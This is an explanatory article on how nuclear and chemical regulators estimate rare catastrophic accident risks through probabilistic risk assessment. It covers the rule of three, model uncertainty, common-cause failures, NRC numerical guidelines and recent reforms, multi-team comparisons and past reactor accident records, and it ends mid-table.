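# How regulators assess low-probability catastrophic risks under model uncertainty, and what peer review and independent assessment add

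## What is a low-probability catastrophic risk, and who assesses it?

A low-probability catastrophic risk is a possible harm that is very large and too rare for anyone to learn its frequency by counting past cases. Examples include a meltdown at a nuclear reactor and the escape of a dangerous virus from a research laboratory. A regulator, meaning a public body with the legal power to permit or forbid an activity, has to decide whether the reactor may run and whether the laboratory may open. It cannot wait for accidents to happen first, so engineers and scientists build a model of how one could happen, put numbers into it, and calculate how often to expect it. The nuclear industry calls this calculation probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA. Experts often dispute the model, and regulators then have to decide how much to rely on the result and whom to ask for a second opinion.

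### Risk as a list of scenarios

Much of the field uses a definition of risk proposed by Kaplan and Garrick (1981). *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* divides the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each thing that can go wrong is described by a scenario *s*, a likelihood *p* and a consequence *x*. The risk is the complete set of these triplets, R = {(*s*, *p*, *x*)}.

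Take a laboratory that handles a contagious virus. The numbers here are invented.

| Scenario | Chance per year | People infected | Chance × people | Chance per year of at least this many infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker catches the virus and infects nobody | 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.01 | about 1 in 99 |
| An infected worker starts a local outbreak | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | about 1 in 9,900 |
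| The outbreak grows into an epidemic | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Engineers often define risk as the expected loss, which is the product in the fourth column. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* gives this definition first, then the triplets as a more general one. By the first definition, the three scenarios are equally bad. A regulator who saw only the total, 0.03 infections a year, could not tell this laboratory from one where a single worker is infected every thirty-three years and nothing worse can happen. Kaplan and Garrick objected to "probability times consequence" for this reason and preferred "probability and consequence". They wanted the regulator to see the last column instead, which forms a curve when plotted against the number of people infected.

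The word "chance" in the table covers two ideas. In Kaplan and Garrick's usage, a frequency is what an observer would count if the laboratory ran for millions of years, while a probability measures somebody's confidence. Nobody has watched the laboratory for that long, so the analyst can only state a probability *about* the frequency, such as 90% confidence that an epidemic would start less often than once in 200,000 years. If the analyst does this for every scenario, the single curve becomes a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. Aven (2010) makes a similar distinction, treating probabilities as frequencies when a situation can be repeated and as degrees of belief when it is unique.

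### Why counting fails

If the laboratory has run for *n* years without an accident, and each year carried the same independent chance *p* of one, the chance of that record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest *p* reasonably consistent with the record. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With any higher rate, at least 95 in 100 such laboratories would have had an accident by now. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes it as very accurate when *n* is large.

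The rule works well in medicine. Drug regulators rely on it for side effects that no trial patient has suffered, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned to include 1,250 patients on the drug. If none of them had developed liver trouble, the true rate would have been below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence. Rarer harms require much more data. RAND, an American research organisation, calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. That distance is 3 divided by the rate.

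To show that an accident happens less than once in a million years, a laboratory needs about three million years without one. A hundred laboratories could pool their records and show this in thirty thousand years, provided that they were all alike and none of them changed over that time. A real laboratory might have a record of thirty years without an accident, which limits the yearly chance of an accident to about one in ten. If the assessment puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at one in a million, the remaining factor of 100,000 comes from the model.

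The 3/*n* figure is an upper limit, not a best guess, and it leaves out everything known apart from the record. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a new contrast agent for X-rays that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and an analyst who expects the new one to be roughly similar gets a 95% limit of 0.11% from the same 167 patients, about a sixteenth of the first figure. Starting from an assumption meant to add no information doesn't solve the problem, because statisticians commonly use several, and with only ten patients and no reactions they give limits from close to zero up to 24%. Winkler and colleagues conclude that nobody can call such an analysis objective. They recommend stating the prior knowledge openly and reporting the whole range of uncertainty.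 That seems right, though it means that when the record holds no accidents, the answer depends in good part on the assessor's judgement.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Risk analysts call chance variation *aleatory* uncertainty and lack of knowledge *epistemic* uncertainty. Studying laboratory gloves can reduce uncertainty about how often they tear, which is epistemic, but it can't settle beforehand whether one will tear this Tuesday, which is aleatory. The distinction is partly a convention. Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, cite ecologists who classify randomness itself as lack of knowledge, because a process only looks random to people who don't know enough about it. The convention is still useful to regulators because a PRA already accounts for chance. Its diagrams show how chance failures can combine, with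 event trees tracing accidents forward from a first failure and fault trees tracing them backward from a final one. Doubt about whether the analysts drew the right diagrams needs separate treatment.

Bensi and colleagues trace the usual division of that doubt, into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty, to Vesely and Rasmuson in the 1980s. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, bases its guidance on the same division. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) is the current edition.

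**Parameter uncertainty** is doubt about the numbers that go into a model. The virus laboratory may have logged two torn gloves in five years, which is little evidence for estimating a rate. Analysts therefore give the rate a spread of possible values and carry that spread through the calculation. Drouin and colleagues consider these methods fairly mature. They also note that maintenance records do not always show whether a fault would have stopped a component from working, so somebody has to decide which faults to count.

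**Model uncertainty** is doubt about whether the model's structure and assumptions represent the system well enough. Suppose the laboratory's exhaust air passes through two filters, and each fails once in a thousand times. If the failures are independent, both filters fail together once in a million times. If one botched maintenance visit can spoil both, the figure might be one in ten thousand. Putting a range around "one in a thousand" doesn't capture that hundredfold gap, which comes from the assumption about whether the filters fail independently. Drouin and colleagues use the term only when several approaches are available and none is clearly more correct than another. They write that the typical response is to choose one and then run a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the assumptions to see how far the result moves. They concede that the line between model and parameter uncertainty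 is blurry, since a changed number can amount to a slightly changed model.

**Completeness uncertainty** is doubt about the risks that a model leaves out. Some omissions are deliberate. The laboratory's assessors may skip earthquakes because they have no budget for them, and Drouin and colleagues list ageing and organisational factors among the things that PRAs typically omit because there is no agreed way to model them. For a known gap, an analyst can make a deliberately pessimistic estimate and see whether it matters. Other omissions are routes to an accident that nobody thought of. For example, a technician might post a live sample in the belief that the virus in it is dead. The NRC relies on methods outside the calculation, such as safety margins, to protect against these unforeseen routes.

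Critics of the first big American reactor study had complained that its list of accident scenarios could never be finished. Kaplan and Garrick's bolder answer was to add a row called "other" and estimate its frequency like that of any other row. There is always one piece of evidence for this estimate, which is that nothing in the row has happened yet, or it would have a row of its own. But because that evidence is a clean record, the rule of three applies, and a few decades or even a few thousand years of experience cannot by themselves show that the frequency is anywhere near as low as one in a million. Kaplan and Garrick also argued that the analysis of every alternative to a reactor is also incomplete, so incompleteness cannot by itself settle the choice against building one. That is a fair point, though the alternatives may have much longer records.

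Two more terms distinguish the errors a checker might look for. *Verification* means checking that a calculation correctly solves the intended model, and would catch a misplaced decimal point in the filter sum. *Validation* means checking a model against the world for its intended use, for instance by comparing the laboratory's model of contagion with real outbreaks. Not every institution keeps the terms separate. *Experience in independent verification of safety analyses* (2015) reproduces a passage in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, expects an "independent verification" to establish also whether the models and data accurately represent the facility.

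### Who makes the estimate

The party seeking permission usually makes the risk estimate. IAEA's *Safety Assessment for Facilities and Activities* requires the organisation that runs a facility to carry out and document the safety assessment, arrange an independent verification, and submit the result to the regulator. The regulator must then do a separate verification, which the operator may not count as part of its own independent check. American practice is similar. The company that holds or seeks the licence produces the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a standard from two engineering societies requires a peer review, and Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff examine the submission. When the state is the builder, the agency promoting the project may also commission the risk assessment, usually from contractors, as the US Department of Homeland Security did for its animal-disease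 laboratory in Kansas.

This arrangement makes sense because the operator has the drawings, the maintenance logs and staff who know how the equipment behaves in practice, and because it will have to act on the findings.

On Kaplan and Garrick's account, it should not matter who assesses a risk, because two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same risk. In practice, assessors with identical evidence still have to choose a starting assumption when the record is clean, decide which faults count, and judge whether the two filters fail independently. An assessor with a stake in the answer can make a defensible choice each time and still lean the same way every time, perhaps without noticing. Assessors also usually have different evidence. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. For him, reaching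 in carried no risk, but for anyone who knew about the snake it was very risky. Similarly, an operator who knows that a filter leaks would see a higher risk than a regulator who doesn't.

For *Grasping the nettle?*, Khodadadyan, Mythen and colleagues (2021) interviewed practitioners at regulatory bodies in five European countries and New Zealand and reviewed earlier research, some of which found that political pressure and public attitudes can push regulators into errors. They also observe that regulators who have little confidence in the numbers may turn to qualitative judgement. That can be the honest choice, but such judgements tend to describe risk with adjectives, as Paté-Cornell (2025) remarks of assessments that call a risk "small", and these give outsiders little to test.

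The pool of experts is also small. The NRC coordinated its uncertainty guidance with the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, to avoid duplicating work. A former NRC employee who co-wrote the guidance also appears in its acknowledgements as a contractor who commented on the institute's behalf. This overlap suggests how hard it can be to find a reviewer who understands a reactor PRA and has no ties to anyone involved. Nothing about it is improper, and the NRC disclosed it in print.

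### Reading, rerunning and starting again

Peer review usually means that experts who did not write an assessment read and criticise it. This is the outside check that takes the least effort. A virologist reading the laboratory's report might notice that it never mentions posted samples, or doubt that the filters fail independently, but she cannot tell from the text whether the computer code works as described. The NRC staff's review, as Drouin and colleagues describe it, is mostly of this type, because the staff judge the licensee's analysis without building their own. Defenders of PRA often answer its critics by distinguishing good assessments from bad ones, but Rae, Alexander and McDermid point out that doing so is itself a difficult skill.

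Reviewers who obtain the model and its inputs can rerun the calculation and find errors in the code. They can also assume that the filters' failures are linked rather than independent, which changes the answer a hundredfold. They cannot easily get beyond the original list of scenarios, so if that list omits the post, the rerun will too.

A new assessment is the most expensive option. A team independent of the assessed party develops its own scenarios, chooses its own models and data, and produces a separate estimate. If the two estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, the regulator learns something about model uncertainty that neither assessment would have revealed alone. Agreement is harder to interpret because both teams may have trained in the same places and used the same few records.

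## How do regulators calculate the probability of an accident that has never happened?

An accident that has never happened is usually a chain of events that have each happened before. Reactors lose their main water supply, pumps fail to start, and technicians leave valves shut, all often enough to be counted. By the rule of three, about 300 trial starts without a failure would show that a pump fails less than once in 100 attempts, and a power station can run that many trials. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines such counts into a frequency for the whole chain. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the disagreement is about which events belong in the chain and whether one failure makes the next more likely.

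### Following one accident through the calculation

A hypothetical reactor, much simpler than a real one, needs a constant flow of water to keep its core from overheating. If the main supply stops, two backup pumps should start.

Analysts begin by listing *initiating events*, the disruptions that safeguards must respond to. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2022), a guide to PRAs for new reactor types, covers floods, fires, earthquakes and high winds as well as faults inside the plant. To keep the list manageable, analysts group similar events. Pipe breaks can be any size, for example, so analysts sort them into a few classes and treat all the breaks in a class alike. The invented reactor has a single initiating event, the loss of its main water supply, which happens about once in ten years, or 0.1 times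 a year.

They then draw an event tree, which branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. The tree in this example branches once. If at least one backup pump starts, the core stays cool, and if neither does, the core melts. Someone must first establish that one pump is enough, usually by simulating the flow of heat and water. If the core needed both pumps, the failure of either would cause the accident, and the accident's frequency would be about 1 in 500 a year.

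A fault tree supplies the probability at the branching point. The NRC's historian, Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, traces fault trees to Bell Labs, which created them in 1962 for the American missile programme. The analyst writes "no water from either pump" at the top and works down to the causes. Both pumps must fail, and each can fail in several ways:

| Why a pump fails | Failures per 1,000 demands |
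|---|---|
| The motor does not start | 4 |
| A valve sticks | 3 |
| A technician left a valve shut after maintenance | 2 |
| The power supply fails | 1 |
| Total | 10 |

Few plants have had enough pump failures to fill in such a table from their own records. Analysts commonly start from figures pooled across the industry and adjust them with the plant's own log, much as Winkler and colleagues did with the X-ray contrast agents. Someone still has to judge which other pumps are similar enough to include in the pool.

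Human errors are harder to count because they depend heavily on circumstances. Analysts typically break a task into steps, give each step a basic error rate, and adjust it for things like time pressure and training. Suppose the crew could still save the core by connecting a fire pump within half an hour, and would fail one time in ten. Including that action would cut the estimated accident frequency tenfold. Analysts can easily overstate this benefit, because a crew that has misread one alarm is more likely to misread the next, and whatever stopped the pumps may also have blacked out the control room. The rest of the example leaves the fire pump out.

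If the two pumps fail independently, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of demands. With 0.1 demands a year, the accident frequency is 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

Now suppose that one power supply feeds both pumps, and that power failures cause a tenth of each pump's failures. A power failure now disables both pumps at once. The chance of losing both is 0.001 from the shared supply plus 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 from all other causes, or about 0.00108. The accident frequency rises elevenfold, to about 1.1 in 10,000 a year, although neither pump is less reliable than before.

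An analyst can find a shared power supply on the drawings and add it to the fault tree, but the drawings don't show a manufacturing defect in both pumps or a technician who will misadjust both on the same afternoon. The simplest way to account for these common-cause failures is to assume that a fixed fraction of all failures, called the beta factor, disables every similar component together. The table shows how a beta factor of one tenth affects some possible designs.

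| Backup pumps | Accidents per year if all failures are independent | Accidents per year if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical | 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| Three identical | 1 in 10 million | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| Two identical, one of a different design | 1 in 10 million | 1.1 in a million |

Adding a third identical pump cuts the calculated accident frequency by a factor of 100 if the analyst assumes that the pumps fail independently, but by only about 7% if the analyst allows for shared causes of failure. A third pump of a different design reduces the frequency far more, provided that the shared cause can't affect it too.

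Real estimates have differed by much more than this. In the late 1960s, American regulators worried that a reactor's emergency shutdown system might fail during a routine upset. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the regulators' advisory committee, estimated that it failed about once in a thousand demands, allowing for common causes such as a manufacturing defect, which had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. The reactor manufacturer General Electric put the odds of such an accident at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Wellock reports that other experts in three countries gave figures between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and that one of the regulators' technical advisers called General Electric's number "nonsense". A number that small is hard to reach without multiplying many failure probabilities as if they were independent.

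### Consequences and the total

A core may melt without hurting anyone outside the plant if the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, holds. A Level 1 PRA therefore stops at core damage, a Level 2 PRA traces how radioactive material would escape the building, and a Level 3 PRA uses the weather, the nearby population and the speed of evacuation to estimate doses and deaths. A release is "early" if it happens before emergency measures such as evacuation have taken effect. If the invented reactor's containment failed early in one core-damage accident out of ten, the plant would have a large early release about 1.1 times in 100,000 years.

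American regulators mostly work with the frequencies of core damage and of large early release. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, treats the first as a stand-in for the risk of death from cancer and the second as a stand-in for the risk of early death from radiation. Plant owners may use the health risks directly, but would then need a Level 3 PRA, and the NRC would want to examine its assumptions more closely.

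The last step is to add up the frequencies of all the sequences, across every initiating event and every state of the plant. NRC staff consider it mathematically correct to add average values, but warn that the estimates for some hazards may be too high or too low, depending on how well developed the methods are. A total can thus combine a well-founded figure for pump failures with a deliberately pessimistic one for fires, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell which part is which.

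### Designing against the worst credible accident

Regulators licensed reactors long before anyone could do this calculation, and they still use much of the older method. The regulator chooses a set of severe but credible accidents, called *design-basis accidents*, and the applicant shows, using pessimistic assumptions, that the plant would withstand each of them. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), from the advocacy group Nuclear Innovation Alliance, calls this type of regulation *deterministic*, meaning that it assesses safety without considering how probable an event is.

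For the invented reactor, the applicant would assume that the main water supply has stopped and one backup pump has failed, then show that the remaining pump keeps the core well below the temperature at which it is damaged. The distance below that temperature is the safety margin. Assuming one additional failure is called the single-failure criterion. Applying it would reveal the weakness of the shared power supply, because a single failure there disables both pumps, but it would miss a defect built into both pumps.

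The third ingredient is *defence in depth*, which means adding layers of protection in case earlier ones fail. The NRC describes four layers. The plant should withstand hazards and seldom suffer upsets, an upset should not lead to core damage, the containment should hold what a damaged core releases, and siting and evacuation should protect the public from anything that escapes.

The older method needs no failure rates, which was a decisive advantage when nobody had good ones. In the mid-1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, obtained two estimates of the chance of a major accident. One was as high as 1 in 500 years of operation, and the other ranged from 1 in 100 million down to 1 in 10 quadrillion. According to Wellock, the regulatory staff judged them useless. The method's layers of defence also give some protection against accidents that nobody has thought of. A containment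 building can help even if the analyst guessed the wrong beta factor or left out the initiating event.

Its main weakness is that someone must judge which accidents are "credible". In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer objected that the choice of design-basis accidents was arbitrary. He proposed considering a whole spectrum of accidents and setting a limit curve that permitted larger releases only at lower frequencies. He made the limit stricter still for the largest accidents because he believed the public minded one big accident more than many small ones.

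Concentrating on a few dramatic accidents can also draw attention away from dull ones. General Electric was right to argue in the 1960s that the official list overlooked small mishaps that could grow. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full reactor PRA, attributed much of the risk to small pipe breaks, human error and common causes. A PRA can rank such contributors, which helps an owner decide whether to buy a third pump or retrain the technicians. It can also reveal expensive requirements that prevent very little. These uses depend less on an accurate total frequency, because errors that make the total badly wrong may leave the ranking unchanged.

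The older method also relied on probability, because calling an accident "not credible" is a probability estimate, though one without a number that anyone can check. Wellock recounts that until 1966 engineers could claim that even the worst accident would harm nobody because the containment would hold. Then they realised that the molten core of a large reactor might breach it. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that from then on they had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very improbable.

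The NRC now uses both methods, which it calls *risk-informed* regulation. An owner who wants to change a plant must show that it will still have adequate layers of defence, adequate safety margins and a low calculated risk. NRC staff acknowledge that a looser policy could in theory drop measures whose removal hardly affects the total calculated risk. They rejected that policy because of the uncertainties, and because new safety problems keep turning up even in a mature industry. Their caution seems justified, given how much a single assumption changed the two-pump estimate.

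### The numerical limits

Regulators have put numbers on acceptable risk in several industries, but the numbers limit different things.

| Number | What it limits | How strictly it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | The rise in core damage frequency from one change to an American reactor | The NRC would not normally consider a larger rise |
| 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | The reactor's total core damage frequency, if a change would raise it by more than 1 in a million | Guideline with deliberately blurred edges |
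| 1 in a billion per flight hour | Each way that an airliner's systems could fail catastrophically | Guidance on how to meet a binding rule |
| 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, 1 in 10,000 for the public | One person's risk of death from a hazardous activity in Britain | Guidance on what is intolerable; the duty to reduce risk further is law |
| 1 in 5,000 a year | An accident that kills 50 or more people at one British site | Guidance on what is intolerable |

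The American reactor figures come from Regulatory Guide 1.174, which applies when the owner of an existing reactor asks to change its design or operation. An increase in core damage frequency below 1 in a million a year is "very small", and the owner need not calculate the plant's total frequency. If the increase is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the owner must show that the total is below 1 in 10,000. Every limit for large early releases is ten times lower. The NRC derives the limits on the totals from its 1986 safety goals, under which a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks that people face.

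A plant can exceed 1 in 10,000 without breaking the law, because the guide is not a regulation. The NRC describes the boundaries as indicative, since the models are too approximate to decide a case on the numbers alone. It applies the boundaries more strictly where it lets owners approve their own changes. An owner whose result exceeds a boundary can't treat the guideline as met and has to take the case to the NRC.

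In the two-pump example, the result still depends heavily on the model. Suppose the owner wants to test the pumps less often and expects each to fail 12 times in 1,000 demands instead of 10. If failures are independent, the accident frequency rises by 4.4 in a million a year, and the NRC could consider the request. If a tenth of failures are shared by both pumps, it rises by 24 in a million a year, which the NRC would not normally consider, and the total accident frequency is over 1 in 10,000 a year even before the change.

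The aviation figure differs in that it applies to each possible catastrophic failure separately. American and European rules for large aircraft require a catastrophic system failure to be "extremely improbable" and forbid any single failure from causing one. The accompanying guidance puts this at one in a billion per flight hour. The figure comes from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents came from system failures, or 1 in 10 million flight hours, and that rate was divided among an assumed hundred possible catastrophic failures. An airliner that met the limit for every failure could therefore still crash from system failures about once in 10 million flight hours, a hundred times the limit for a single failure. The limit leaves out most of the risk from pilots and weather.

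Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace risks, published its tolerability limits in 2001. A risk above these limits is unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances. If a risk is below them, the operator must still keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The regulator regards a risk as broadly acceptable only at about 1 in a million a year. Operators must therefore do more than meet the limits, whereas an aircraft manufacturer that meets one in a billion has largely done what is required.

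American radiation rules have long imposed a similar duty, to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing it with fixed dose limits, according to The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal did not lower safety standards. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replied that workers and the public would receive higher doses to save the industry money.

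### What the American reforms have changed

The dose proposal is part of a wholesale revision of NRC regulations that President Trump ordered in May 2025 through Executive Order 14300. The guideline values in Regulatory Guide 1.174 have not changed so far, but the reforms have expanded the use of PRA.

Part 53, a new voluntary route to a licence, became final in March 2026. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that PRA mostly supplements the older rules, but under Part 53 it is central to deciding which equipment matters for safety and how to plan for emergencies. Applicants also propose their own risk measures and targets, and the NRC does not require a plant to demonstrate continuously that it meets those targets. In August the agency published its *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026) on choosing them.

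A much broader proposal followed in July 2026. The NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides for a public meeting, gave December as the expected date for the final rule. Draft guidance issued with the proposal would define "credible" numerically. Initiating events that occur at least once in 10,000 reactor-years would count as design-basis events, and applicants would analyse them using the traditional pessimistic assumptions. Applicants could use realistic assumptions for events that occur between once in 10,000 and once in a million reactor-years. They would not need to analyse rarer events unless another regulation required it.

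This partly answers Farmer's complaint. Analysts would have to sort events by the upper end of the uncertainty range, which would make it harder to dismiss an event merely because little is known about it. But no record is long enough to check the lower line, so the decision to ignore an event would still rest on a model or a physical argument.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an expert panel that Congress established in 1957, supported the proposal in broad terms. In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), it suggested adding limits on consequences within each frequency band and questioned the draft's assumption that any plant complying with the existing rules has enough defence in depth. Those rules grew out of experience with large water-cooled reactors, and a design with a different coolant may fail in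 other ways.

Another part of the proposal would let owners use PRA results to approve some changes without asking the NRC. Each change would have to raise core damage frequency by less than 1 in 2 million a year, half the "very small" threshold in Regulatory Guide 1.174, and leave the total below 1 in 10,000 a year. The pump-testing change would not qualify under either assumption about shared failures. But a reactor starting at 1 in 20,000 could make about a hundred changes of nearly the permitted size before reaching the limit on the total. Margins and defence in depth are supposed to prevent this gradual loss of safety, but ACRS found little guidance on how owners should judge them. NRC staff currently check that judgement when they review a request, and the committee recommended that they focus on it in their early audits of self-approved changes.

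The NRC has proposed a separate licensing route for very small reactors that still uses the worst-accident method. Applicants could enter it by showing that an accident would expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation. According to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, they could base this on a "maximum hypothetical accident", which is deliberately pessimistic, or a "maximum credible accident", which leaves out physically unrealistic assumptions. This may well be the better method for a reactor with little fuel, because if even the pessimistic case does little harm, nobody needs to estimate how often the pumps fail together.

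## Can such an estimate be tested, and how have past estimates fared?

The estimates for the invented two-pump reactor differed elevenfold, depending on whether some of the pumps' failures had a shared cause. Even if the reactor ran for its whole working life without an accident, its owner would not know which estimate was closer. Nobody can validate the overall estimate directly, but engineers can test parts of the model and check whether separate analysts reach the same answer. For a few technologies, enough accidents have happened to compare with what experts expected.

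### Testing the parts

The easiest thing to test is a sub-model, meaning one piece of the calculation. Engineers can start a pump several hundred times, or blow steam through a scale model of a reactor vessel and see whether the computer code gets the temperatures right. Sornette, Davis and colleagues, in *Algorithm for Model Validation*, treat such tests as steps in a gradual build-up of trust. After each test, the trust *V* in a model changes by a multiplier *F*:

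*V*(after) = *V*(before) × *F*(*p*, *q*, *c*)

Here *p* is how well the model accounts for the result, *q* is how well the alternatives do, and *c* is how new the test's conditions are. *F* is above 1 if the model does well and below 1 if it does badly. Starting the same pump another hundred times in a quiet building tests little that is new, while deliberately cutting the shared power supply tests more. The weak point is *c*, which Sornette and colleagues admit is a matter of expert judgement. They say it is a fundamental problem to decide how relevant a test is when its conditions don't overlap with those of the decision. This is normal for reactors, where pumps that pass monthly tests may have to start after an earthquake.

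Near misses come closer to the real conditions. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme focused mainly on the risk from all operating plants over a given period, not the risk from each one. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two measures. If something has gone wrong, such as a loss of power, analysts calculate the probability that the core would have been damaged given what had already failed. If equipment was only out of order, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage.

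American nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts screened out 141 and studied the other 24 (Hunter 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). That October, a relief valve at the South Texas Project failed to open when operators used the control-room switch. Hunter (2025), in *Final ASP Analysis*, put the added probability of core damage at 3 in a million.

Such a score depends on the same model that it might be used to check. Suppose the invented reactor loses its main water supply and one pump fails, but the other pump prevents core damage. The chance that the second pump would have failed too is 1 in 100 if failures are independent, and about 11 in 100 if a tenth of failures have a cause that disables both pumps. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will therefore underestimate how close the reactor came to core damage, as well as the risk of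 a future accident.

Counting near misses is a better test than scoring them. If a hundred such plants each test both pumps once a month, they complete 10,000 paired tests in a little over eight years. Both pumps should fail in the same test about once if their failures are independent, and about eleven times if a tenth of failures are shared. The owners would know within a decade which assumption was closer, without any accident. The NRC uses its programme partly in this way, to update its own plant models with what it learns about common-cause failures and operators' recovery actions. But the tests would not detect a route to core damage that bypasses the pumps.

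Analysts can also back-test by making an estimate from the data available up to some year and comparing it with what followed. For accidents, this usually means pooling data from a whole industry. The estimate also has to predate the accidents, because analysts repair their models after each one, and a repaired model will fit the accidents that came before it.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

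The last method is to have several teams assess the same plant. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the best-documented exercise of this type, the European ASSURANCE project. From 1998 to 2001, seven teams assessed a real ammonia store with a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The teams included consultants, national laboratories, a university and Britain's Health and Safety Executive. They made one site visit, received the same documents and shared the answers to one another's questions. Six teams calculated accident frequencies, and the seventh counted the independent barriers against each accident.

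The organisers compared the six sets of frequencies for eleven accidents that every team had been asked to assess. The differences were so large that the organisers suspected misunderstandings, and they found some. For example, when the teams estimated how often one pipe would rupture, one considered ten metres of it and another considered 900. The organisers then specified the pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and the teams recalculated the frequencies.

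| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, first round | Highest ÷ lowest, second round |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe ruptures | 20,000 | 6 |
| A ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 600 |
| A truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

For the pipe, nearly all of the disagreement had come from how the question was posed. This was not true of the unloading arms. One team divided the truck-arm accident into four causes, including a truck driving off too early and a badly connected flange. It could find published failure rates for only one of the four, and its guesses for the other three made up most of the total. Without that team, the remaining five differed by a factor of 40, but excluding it would discard the estimate of the team that had thought hardest about how such an accident might start. For the truck tank,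 the second round widened the disagreement because one team raised its figure more than 600-fold.

The teams disagreed about consequences too. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that the steel tank vanished and released everything into the air. Others assumed that the surrounding concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof would break. If a ship's tank spilled ammonia onto the river, the teams expected anything from 8% to 60% of it to evaporate. Their estimates of how far away the gas could still kill one person in a hundred in poor weather ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

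A comparison of this type can show that at least one estimate is wrong and give a minimum size for the error. If two estimates differ by a factor of 14,000, at least one of them is off by a factor of 118 (the square root of 14,000) or more. The comparison can't confirm either estimate, because, as Sornette and colleagues point out, comparing computer codes with one another doesn't validate any of them unless someone also compares them with observations. Lauridsen and colleagues also cite an earlier European exercise in which each team's own error range was much narrower than the spread between teams. A regulator who receives only one assessment should therefore bear in mind that its error range may understate the uncertainty.

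The spread did not always matter to the decision. The teams' estimates of how many people an accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year would affect ranged from 20 to 2,000. The Dutch limit was 10, so every team put the plant over it. They agreed because the organisers had invented an unrealistically dense population around the plant. Had the estimates been closer to the limit, the choice of team could have decided whether the plant met it. A town planner considering only the rupture of a pressurised tank would have drawn a danger zone of 570 metres from one team's results and 3,800 metres from another's.

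### Meltdowns and the estimates

Nuclear reactors provide the longest record for testing past estimates. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage accidents in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. The total is three if the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors, counts as one accident, and five if each reactor counts separately. At an average frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, about one accident would have been expected.

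Small numbers vary a lot by chance, so this may be less damning than it looks. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate, the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events, gives the probability of three or more. The table assumes 15,000 reactor-years.

| Assumed core damage frequency per reactor-year | Accidents expected | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 19% |
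| 1 in 20,000 | 0.75 | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.05% |

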